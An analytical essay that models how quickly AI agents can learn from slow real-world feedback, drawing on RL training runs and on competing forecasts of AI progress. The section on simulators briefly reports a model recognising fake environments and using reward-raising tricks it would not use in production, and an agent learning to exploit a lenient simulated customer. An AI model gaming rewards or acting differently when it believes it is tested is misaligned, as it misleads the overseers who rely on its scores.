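At the recent pace of the GPT-5 protein project, ten years would allow about 180 rounds. Whether that's a lot depends on how much each round adds. An estimate of learning speed needs five inputs:

- $L$, the length of a round
- $N$, the number of rounds needed to reach a target
- $g$, the gain from the first round
- $s$, how quickly later gains shrink
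- $q$, the share of the gain that carries over to another task

If each round waits for the last, reaching the target takes $L \times N$.

| Length of a round | Rounds per year, at most | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1,750 | 2 days | 104 days |
| 1 day | 365 | 10 days | 1.4 years |
| 30 days | 12 | 10 months | 41 years |
| 180 days | 2 | 4.9 years | 247 years |

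Learning can realistically take 10 rounds of data collection or 500, depending on the kind of learning. BREMEN learned simulated robot tasks in 5 to 10 deployments, while large training runs for language models collect new data hundreds or thousands of times. With a 30-day wait per round, 10 rounds would take about ten months and 500 would take about 41 years, so a forecast needs the number of rounds as well as the wait.

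### Round counts from simulated training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives unusually complete training figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Training took 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. But the model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 updates, so it collected new data only 650 times. The run took 198 hours on 512 processors, or about 18 minutes per collection.

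The relevant number for deployment learning is 650 rounds, which would take 53 years at 30 days each. Multiplying the 30-day wait by the number of updates instead would overstate the time as 855 years.

Other recent runs cover longer and more varied tasks. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) is about answering questions on long documents, *CUA-Gym* (2026) is about operating a desktop computer, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) is about writing efficient code. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), agents repair real software. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) combines training on mathematics, science, coding and web research.

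| Run | Size | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, coding agent | 4,000 steps in 16 hours | 14 seconds |
| *CUA-Gym* | 1,000 steps in 5 days, on 2,000 virtual machines | 7 minutes |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 650 collections of 8,192 answers in 8 days | 18 minutes per collection |
| *INTELLECT-3* | 4,096 episodes per step | 25 minutes |
| *Beyond Reward Engineering*, 8-billion-parameter model | 100 steps of 1,024 answers in 50 hours | 30 minutes |
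| *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, 32-billion-parameter model | 512 episodes per step | 36 to 39 minutes |

At 25 minutes a step, a developer could take about 21,000 steps a year, twelve times as many as Cursor's five-hour loop allows.

The number of steps in a published run isn't necessarily the number the model needed. INTELLECT-3's benchmark scores were still rising when its training stopped. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes continuing the best run for another 21 days on 224 processors after the model's release. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 processor-hours for 7,400 steps, which would be about 52 days on the 80 processors they used per run.

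Li and colleagues split the speed of training into performance gained per episode and episodes processed per hour. If $J$ is performance, $N_e$ the number of episodes and $t$ the time, then

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \frac{dJ}{dN_e} \cdot \frac{dN_e}{dt}$$

A company with a million customers could score well on both factors and still learn slowly, because neither includes the wait before an episode's outcome is known. In simulated training that wait is short enough to ignore, but it is becoming harder to ignore.

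### Simulated rounds are slowing down too

A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters typically takes 15 to 20 minutes to write one batch of answers, according to *SortedRL* (2026). Agents take longer because they also have to wait for the programs they run. The software agents in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* had a limit of 20 minutes per attempt, which is at least half the length of the average step.

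Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained an agent to reproduce published AI research, which involves running the experiments. A full attempt could take more than 12 hours. Each round of simulated training on full attempts would therefore have taken longer than a round of Cursor's production loop, and 500 rounds at 12 hours each would have taken 250 days. Liu and colleagues considered training on full attempts infeasible, so they cut attempts off after two hours, then four, then six.

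Cutting attempts short is a kind of proxy, since the judge scores whatever the agent has finished. It worked reasonably well here. The agent's average score rose from 55.9 to 57.3 after the two-hour stage, 58.7 after the four-hour stage and 62.6 after the six-hour stage, which brought the largest gain.

Longer tasks are likely to make this more common. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that the average transcript of a demanding training task is about 100,000 tokens long and forecasts that it will be about 500,000 a year later. If a model wrote all 500,000 tokens itself, at an assumed 100 tokens per second, one attempt would take about 83 minutes.

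### Public guesses about steps and attempts

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, guessed that a developer might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task at $0.10 to $1 each, which gives the post's figure of $10 to $1,000 per task. A reader on Redwood Research's blog, where the post also appears, replied that this estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, guessing that AI companies want about 100 training steps with about 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts.

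I don't think the two figures measure the same thing, although the reader's multiplication is right. Greenblatt's figure is the number of attempts at one task. A training step usually covers many tasks, so a single task would get 10,000 attempts only if all 100 steps used only that task. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 5.3 million answers during training, but only about 26 per question, since it went through its questions 1.6 times with 16 answers each time. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice.

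Mechanize estimates 64 attempts per task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task. Mechanize takes the figure of 64 from the DeepSeek-R1 run, but the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives 16 answers per question, which would lower the cost to $120 per task.

For deployment learning, the useful part of the reader's guess is the figure of 100 steps. If each step needed fresh outcomes, 100 steps would take 21 days with five-hour rounds and 8.2 years with 30-day rounds. But the guess is about simulated software tasks, and a model learning from customers could need many more steps or far fewer.

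### What each round adds

Let $P_0$ be the agent's starting performance, such as its number of sales per thousand leads, and $P_n$ its performance after $n$ rounds. A simple model of compounding is

$$\frac{P_n}{P_0} = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{g}{k^{s}}\right)$$

With $s = 0$, every round adds the same percentage. With $s = 0.5$, the hundredth round adds a tenth as much as the first, and with $s = 1$ it adds a hundredth as much. Returns can also saturate, so that performance approaches a ceiling and each round closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

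The next table shows the improvement after one year, assuming a first-round gain of 1% in every case and, for saturating returns, a ceiling at twice the starting performance.

| Length of a round | Constant, $s=0$ | Shrinking, $s=0.5$ | Shrinking fast, $s=1$ | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 37 million times | +128% | +8.4% | +100% |
| 1 day | 38 times | +44% | +6.7% | +97% |
| 30 days | +12.7% | +5.8% | +3.1% | +11.4% |
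| 180 days | +2.0% | +1.7% | +1.5% | +2.0% |

The choice of curve hardly matters with half-yearly rounds, because the agent doesn't get far along any of them, but it matters more than anything else with five-hour rounds. Constant returns are also impossible at that pace, since a signing rate of 2% can't rise 37-million-fold. Anyone who multiplies a small gain by the number of rounds in a year is assuming that gains don't shrink, and should justify that assumption.

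Published production results don't show which curve is right. For illustration, if Cursor's 2.28% rise in edits that persisted was a relative gain and took 10 rounds, a year of such rounds at the same rate of improvement would multiply the share of persisting edits by 52. If the same relative gain took 100 rounds, the share would rise by 48% in a year.

Simulated training provides better measurements. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 650 rounds of data collection, an average of about 0.1 percentage points per round. At that rate, a company with 30-day rounds would gain a little over one point a year. But part of the improvement came from the developers doubling the maximum answer length at step 8,200, after which the score jumped.

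Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses a chart from OpenAI that points to rapidly shrinking returns. In Toby Ord's reading, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. If training is proportional to the number of rounds, going from 100 to 1,000 rounds adds only as much as going from 10 to 100. With 30-day rounds, going from 10 to 100 would take 7.4 years, and going from 100 to 1,000 would take 74 years.

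Epoch AI gives good reasons not to rely heavily on this slope. The chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and methods have probably improved since. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, their own method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

Khatri and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fitted their runs better than a power law. If $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the ceiling and $C$ the compute used so far, the score is

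$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

The model has made half of its possible gain when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of the largest run closely predicted the second half.

An S-shaped curve could easily mislead a company with slow rounds. Suppose $B = 2$, every round uses the same compute, and the midpoint comes at round 500. After 12 rounds, the agent would have made less than 0.1% of its possible gain. A company with 30-day rounds might sensibly give up after that year, although the same method with five-hour rounds would reach the midpoint in 104 days. (Khatri and colleagues leave the earliest part of training out of their fits, so the curve may be wrong about the first 12 rounds.)

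Human organisations show shrinking returns as well. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed per plane fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output doubled. If an agent's learning followed this pattern, with each 30-day round counted as one unit of output, its experience would double three or four times in the first year, once in the second, and once more over the third and fourth years combined. But Wright counted planes rather than rounds, and a factory can double its total output sooner by building more planes at once.

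In the 1980s, Arthur Schneiderman of the chipmaker Analog Devices described quality programmes by their *half-life*, the time they took to halve a defect rate. Half-lives ranged from about a month for simple processes in one department to almost two years for complicated ones involving several organisations. A nine-month half-life means removing about 7% of the remaining defects each month. That rate is monthly and already includes the organisation's delays, so it is not a valid estimate of the gain per round for an agent with five-hour rounds.

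### Which input changes the answer most

The rows below compare how each input affects the time an agent needs to improve by 10%. The baseline assumes 30-day rounds, a first-round gain of 1% and $s = 0.5$, and each row changes one of these assumptions.

| Change | Rounds needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2.5 years |
| Rounds take 5 hours | 30 | 6 days |
| Rounds take 180 days | 30 | 15 years |
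| First gain is 2% | 10 | 10 months |
| First gain is 0.5% | 105 | 8.6 years |
| Gains don't shrink ($s=0$) | 10 | 10 months |
| Gains shrink fast ($s=1$) | 7,800 | 640 years |
| Target is a different task, with 30% transfer | 229 | 19 years |

Round length and the rate at which gains shrink affect the estimated time most, each changing it by a factor of about 800 over the ranges shown. Doubling the first round's gain cuts the time by two-thirds, however, while halving the round length cuts it only by half. A company that could halve its round length by rewarding early merges should therefore check how much that lowers the gain per round.

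A company can measure the length of its rounds from a few weeks of records, but it is much harder to measure how quickly the gains shrink from round to round. After a year of 30-day rounds, the agent would be 5.8% better if $s = 0.5$ and 3.1% better if $s = 1$. If 2% of leads sign, distinguishing the two would take more than a million leads per group. The company could finish its first year without knowing whether a 10% improvement was 18 months or several centuries away.

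The 30% transfer figure is loosely based on *KLong*. *KLong* used reinforcement learning to reward an agent only for reproducing research, which raised its score on that task by 6.7 points. Without further training, its success rate also rose by 2.0 points on real software issues, 2.1 on command-line tasks and 2.7 on security tasks, which is 30% to 40% of the original gain. These tests had few tasks, and the command-line gain is one extra success out of 48. The agent also gained medals in two machine-learning competitions but lost its medal in a third.

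What a model learns from one customer may also transfer only partly to others. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for organisations whose coding patterns differ from the general population's. Such a version might improve more per round on its own organisation's work, but each organisation would supply fewer episodes than all customers together.

### Overlap, proxies and practice

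So far each round has waited for the last. Suppose instead that a company starts a new batch every $\Delta$ hours, and that the longest chain of lessons in which each depends on the one before has $D$ links. The time for $N$ updates is then roughly

$$T \approx \max(D L,\; L + N\Delta)$$

The table applies this to 500 updates with a 30-day wait, and adds two other ways of shortening the wait.

| Method | What it assumes | Time |
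|---|---|---|
| Wait for each round | – | 41 years |
| Start a batch every 5 hours | No lesson depends on an earlier one | 134 days |
| Start a batch every 5 hours | Longest chain has 10 lessons | 300 days |
| Start a batch every 5 hours | Longest chain has 100 lessons | 8.2 years |
| Train on a 3-day proxy | The proxy is as good as the real outcome | 4.1 years |
| Practise in a learned model | 50 useful practice rounds for each real round | 10 months |

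Overlap can give the shortest time only if the chain is short, and nobody knows how long it is for a job like selling software. The figures also don't include any harm from training on old outcomes.

A proxy's quality can matter more than its speed. In the earlier example, with 30-day rounds and $s = 0.5$, the agent needed 30 rounds, or 2.5 years, to improve by 10%. With a 3-day proxy, if half of each gain carried over to the real outcome, the agent would need 105 rounds but would finish in about 10 months. If only a quarter carried over, it would need 392 rounds, or 3.2 years, which is slower than waiting for the real outcomes. For a proxy that is ten times faster to save time, about a third of each gain has to carry over.

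The remaining option is for the agent to learn a world model and practise inside it. The best-known demonstration is EfficientZero, from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). After about two hours of play on each Atari game, it beat the human benchmark on average. DQN, an earlier system that learned without a world model, needed about 500 times as much play to do comparably well.

EfficientZero learned to predict the rewards that would follow a sequence of moves and how promising the resulting position would be. Before each move, it searched through many imagined sequences and favoured the ones with the best predicted results. It then trained on its own searches, and could search old games again as its model improved. This let it learn far more from each minute of real play.

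The two hours measure how much experience EfficientZero needed, not how many rounds. It kept changing its policy as it played, and the game responded at once. With a 30-day wait after each change, those two hours of play could have taken decades. BREMEN, which also practised in a learned model, is the closer precedent for slow feedback because it needed few deployments.

Learned simulators now work for much richer games. The model in *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) was trained on about 28 hours of recordings and generates consistent gameplay in response to a player's inputs. It runs 79 times faster than the model it builds on, with a modest loss of quality. The work was meant to help people design games, so it isn't evidence that an agent trained inside the simulator would play the real game well. Still, 28 hours is little enough data that many companies could collect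 the equivalent for their own software.

### What simulators leave out

Fast simulated practice can make up for a lot of inaccuracy. Suppose simulated rounds take 18 minutes, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, and only 5% of the gain carries over to real sales. With a first gain of 1% and $s = 0.5$, the agent would have to triple its simulated performance to sell 10% more. That would take 3,100 rounds, or 39 days. Reaching the same 10% through real 30-day rounds would take 2.5 years.

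This advantage disappears if gains in simulation level off. If the agent can at most double its simulated performance and 5% of that gain transfers, its real performance can improve by at most 5%, and more practice won't raise that to 10%. Whether simulation can replace deployment therefore depends less on its speed than on how much of the real job the simulator covers.

People's behaviour is the hardest part to simulate. Jackson and colleagues point out that any model of the user introduces errors. A simulated customer trained on old emails might respond realistically to familiar offers, but it would have little basis for reacting to new ones, which a learning agent is likely to try. If the simulated customer is too easily impressed by free trials, the agent will learn to offer them, and its score will keep rising even though real customers are harder to impress.

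Even the requests that start a task are hard to imitate. Cursor found that descriptions of tasks from its engineers' real sessions had a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public coding benchmarks. The real tasks also needed a median of 181 lines of changes, compared with 7 to 10 for the benchmarks. An agent that practises on the benchmarks gets little experience of working out what a person meant by a short, vague request.

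The agent may also behave differently in a simulator than in real work. Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes recognise a fake environment, and then tries to raise its reward with tricks it wouldn't use in production. Jackson and colleagues note that a successful trick in a simulator just looks like a higher score, while real users tend to complain.

A developer could therefore use simulation for the parts of a job that software can reproduce, and use real rounds only for learning how people respond. If the agent needs just ten real rounds with customers and can learn the rest in simulation, the 30-day waits would add up to ten months. If people's reactions take 500 rounds to learn, faster simulated practice at everything else would hardly shorten the 41 years of waiting.

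## What slow feedback implies for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress also depend on whether a job takes ten rounds of real-world feedback to learn or 500. Some forecasters expect AI to surpass human experts at nearly everything within a year or two, mainly through research by AI systems inside AI companies. Others think AI will first need years of practice in the real economy. Both sides accept that AI improves quickly where feedback is fast, but disagree about how much it can learn from fast feedback alone.

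### The case that real-world practice sets the pace

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence across all fields. The argument runs as follows.

1. Most skills take practice.
2. For the majority of these skills, AI companies have nothing suitable for a model to practise on. The internet contains an enormous amount of working code, but for most jobs it contains only descriptions, commentary and advice.
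3. Better *sample efficiency*, which means learning more from each example, doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulation can't supply the data. Researchers in a data centre can't check whether a simulated skill works outside, and some facts, such as what customers will pay for a new product, don't exist until customers choose.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes what Reed calls "serial time".

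The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI company to improve more on its own tests than at the work itself, and cites the finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass automated tests.

The conclusion depends most on the third premise. No learner can learn from data that doesn't exist, but an efficient one might need very little data once it starts work. If an agent could learn a company's sales process from ten customers, deployment would still be necessary but wouldn't take long. Reed replies that researchers can't develop such a learner without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. That seems too strong, because researchers can already measure how fast a system learns unfamiliar games and software or learns from old business records, although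 good results on these tests would be only indirect evidence of how fast it could learn to sell.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asks why AI has learned to use ordinary websites and office programs more slowly than it has learned to code, although success is easy to check in both. He suggests that for AI to learn a task quickly, the task must also be "grindable", meaning developers can run many attempts in parallel on a simulator they can replay exactly. A thousand agents can each work on a copy of the same code, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same checkout.

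Patel also mentions a shortage of good visual training data and the cost of processing video, so the puzzle is weak evidence that replayability in particular matters. Developers can also copy websites, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies. Nobody can copy a court case, an election or a new business this way, and their outcomes may take months or years. Patel's argument about these cases depends on models continuing to need far more examples than people do.

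Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, argue that the bottleneck lies outside the technology. Narayanan writes in *AI as Normal Technology* that "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". In this account, AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so each improvement can come only after people adopt the previous one, which requires organisations, laws and habits to change. In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI system can't remove these external limits by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

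Narayanan's example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop. Developers can tell within seconds whether a car braked in time, but dangerous situations are rare, so it takes a great many miles to show that the car handles them safely. A larger fleet can cover those miles sooner, so the example is better evidence that proving safety slows development than that waiting for outcomes does.

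In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejects the idea that slow adoption is the underlying problem. Patel points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away, and that an AI with human-like abilities could read a company's messages in minutes. Patel infers that when companies aren't using AI for a job, it's usually because the AI can't yet learn it. On this view, the speed limit would mostly disappear once AI could learn jobs, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to remain.

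### End-to-end training on slow tasks

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, was slightly pessimistic in 2025 about training from start to finish on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days. His Interconnects article *What comes next with reinforcement learning* distinguishes this from more of today's training on quickly checked tasks, which he expected to continue, and from models that learn continually from use, which he thought would need an unpredictable breakthrough.

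The case for optimism about the second is that simple methods have succeeded before. In training on mathematics and code, rewarding the final answer turned out to work better than using a separate model to score each step, which researchers had once thought necessary. Researchers would still have to work out how to assign credit across millions of tokens and how to learn from outdated attempts. Lambert was pessimistic partly because the best methods in robotics don't train the whole behaviour end to end. Reinforcement learning has also relied on parallel attempts and retries, and harder tasks tend to allow fewer of both.

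Research since then has weakened both obstacles. Models have learned from answers generated 256 updates earlier, and assigning credit to individual steps has raised scores on simulated tasks. But none of those experiments used outcomes that took days to arrive, so Lambert's doubt about retries still stands.

AI could become good at long tasks despite slow feedback. Lambert thinks OpenAI probably trained Deep Research, its tool for writing long research reports, on shorter browsing and programming tasks rather than on the quality of the finished reports, and that the long behaviour came from combining those skills. Lambert has also said, in a remark quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, that scaling up current systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. So Lambert's argument is evidence against one training method, but a faster route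 to the same ability may still exist.

### The case that fast feedback is enough

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, defended that route in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier essay by Patel. Patel had argued that progress would slow as tasks got longer, because an agent might work on a tax return for two hours before anyone could see whether the return was right. Mowshowitz answered that a tax return consists of smaller jobs, such as finding receipts and classifying expenses, and that a developer can train and check an agent on each one separately.

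This works well for taxes, because an accountant can check the return without waiting for the tax office, but less well for a sale, where every email can look good and the customer may still not sign. Mowshowitz's argument therefore depends on how often somebody can recognise good work before its consequences appear.

Long contexts offer another way around slow training. Patel describes the optimists' argument that if new employees need six months to become productive, a model might keep six months of work in its context. Patel puts the memory needed at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. At a million tokens per working day, six months would take about 40 terabytes, although newer designs can compress this a great deal.

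A model can often learn from one or two examples in its context, whereas updating its weights usually takes thousands. A long context wouldn't make a six-month sale close sooner, but an agent that can identify why a single sale failed needs fewer sales to learn from.

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ryan Greenblatt argues that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but Greenblatt considers both gaps a matter of degree, and both are shrinking. If that's right, the difference between ten rounds of feedback and 500 depends on the learner as well as the job.

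The most aggressive forecasts also assume that AI will automate AI research. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The reasoning behind such a forecast has four steps.

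1. AI research gets most of its feedback from computers, often within minutes or days.
2. AI systems can therefore learn to do the research, including the choice of experiments.
3. Faster research produces models that learn more efficiently and generalise better.
4. Those models can do other expert work with little slow practice.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, made the third step explicit in an earlier exchange with Patel. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would do so by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to produce the necessary algorithms sooner. Patel later called it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. But researchers often build machines that can do things the researchers can't. The automated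 researcher does need a way to test whether a new learning algorithm works, which leads back to Reed's objection.

The second step also involves some slow feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that people still judged which ideas and results to pursue. Feedback on these choices usually takes weeks or months, though, which is much less time than a drug trial or a political career takes.

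### One model learning from millions of jobs

The best argument that deployment itself could be fast is that copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learn in a shared model. Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", and it could continue even without better algorithms.

Suppose a salesperson completes 50 sales a year for 40 years, or 2,000 in a career. A model that starts 100,000 sales in January, each taking six months, will have the results of 50 such careers by July. Its data will include how hospitals, schools and banks respond to offers that no single salesperson has tried on all three. If selling well is mostly a matter of learning many separate lessons like these, the model could surpass any human after one or two rounds of sales.

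The salesperson, however, had time for 80 successive half-year rounds, and the model has had one. If later lessons depend on acting on earlier ones, the model's extra sales can't replace the missing rounds. Reed's "serial time" therefore limits learning only to the extent that lessons depend on each other in this way, and nobody has measured how much they do for most jobs.

Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, imagines a model that improves every day from millions of sessions. One way to do this is *on-policy self-distillation*. It resembles the way Cursor used hints to train Composer 2.5, except that the "teacher" version of the model is given its notes from a long session of real work instead of a hint. This moves lessons from the context into the weights without needing a final outcome. But the notes add only what the session revealed. If the customer hasn't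 decided yet, the model can learn from them how the company's price list works but not which offers win the contract.

Patel pictures an AI in late 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. It would get feedback 52 times a year, compared with twice a year for an AI learning from sales that take six months. However, the rating is a proxy signal based on a colleague's opinion of the week's work. Silver and Sutton want to replace this kind of human judgement with real consequences.

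Some feedback can't be pooled across users. Patel notes that Cursor's Tab learns the same thing from all its users, and that no company has yet shown a model learning different things for different users. Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive. By Patel's estimate, a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 sequences of text at once, and a single user with personal weights could get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. Large firms could supply that many sequences on their own, unlike small shops.

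Companies also have to agree to share their data. Reed expects owners of data about real economic activity to gain bargaining power, while Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who share data, or to keep their best models from those who refuse.

### What the 2026 evidence supports

The evidence for rapid progress is strong where answers are easy to check. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

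AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into an AI-driven speedup of about 1.7 times, which fits $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

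*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that naively extrapolating this acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speedup came from better judgement and how much from running more experiments.

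This counts against the view that AI research itself will stay slow. It is a much weaker objection to Reed, who accepts that AI may automate AI research and disputes only the consequences drawn from that. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from measures of AI development, such as researchers' reported productivity, the share of research tasks that AI automates, and *research taste* (skill at choosing experiments). But the forecast for all expert work depends on how many real customers or patients the resulting system would need to learn from, which can't be inferred from these measures.

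Some evidence suggests that models improve most at what they practise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. It didn't find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, though there was too little early data to be sure. That machine-learning benchmark gives models no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

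METR also tested work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such a large improvement in one year suggests that skills spread beyond automatically checked tasks.

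None of this directly tests the effect of slow feedback, because work that is hard to score isn't necessarily slow to judge. An expert can rate a proposed evaluation the same day, and a developer could collect thousands of such ratings for training. With a sale, anyone can see whether the customer signed, but only after six months. METR's results therefore provide good evidence about the difficulty of scoring work but little evidence about the effect of delay.

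Results from real work are mixed too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and compares benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's internal data. For the best models in September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models reduced the ratio to 33.

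Using an 80% success rate makes the difference look larger. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. At close to even odds, the agents could handle a few hours of real work, compared with 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. The gap is still roughly 7 to 14 times, though the models and tasks aren't the same.

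The gap supports Reed's warning about tests, but delayed outcomes can't explain much of it, since most of this work happens on computers. Fast feedback evidently isn't enough for good performance, because the same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models, where tests can usually return results quickly.

### Observations that would separate the two sides

Most of the 2026 findings fit both views. The last three rows below would help to tell them apart.

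| Observation | Expected if real-world practice sets the pace | Expected if fast feedback is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and mathematics improve fastest | Yes | Yes |
| AI speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Work that needs judgement lags at first | Yes | Yes |
| New models improve at selling as fast as at coding, without training on real sales | No | Yes |
| A model trained on a year of real outcomes keeps its lead over newer general models | Yes | No |
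| Companies that delay releasing their best models fall behind | Yes | No |

The last row comes from Patel, who predicts that once models learn mainly from deployment, no company will be able to keep its best model private for long. Patel notes that Anthropic reportedly used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it only in June. Anthropic's progress sped up during the same year, so deployment can't yet be the main source of improvement at the frontier. This is consistent with Patel's prediction, which is about models that don't exist yet. In January, Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, but in August Patel still described it as a future development.

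SMB Bench provides an early, simulated version of the fourth row. None of the nine models studied in detail clearly responded more when their own mistakes were driving customers away. If the next few generations of models do so after training only on other tasks, that would be evidence for generalisation.

The software company could test the fifth row. It could train this year's agent on twelve months of real sales, then randomly assign new customers either to that agent or to next year's general model, not trained on any of the company's sales. If the general model did clearly better, progress elsewhere would have helped more than a year of the company's own experience. The company would also need to know whether the developer had trained the new model on other companies' sales. If so, the improvement might have come from pooled deployment learning, and the result would support Patel's forecast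 rather than the case for fast feedback alone.
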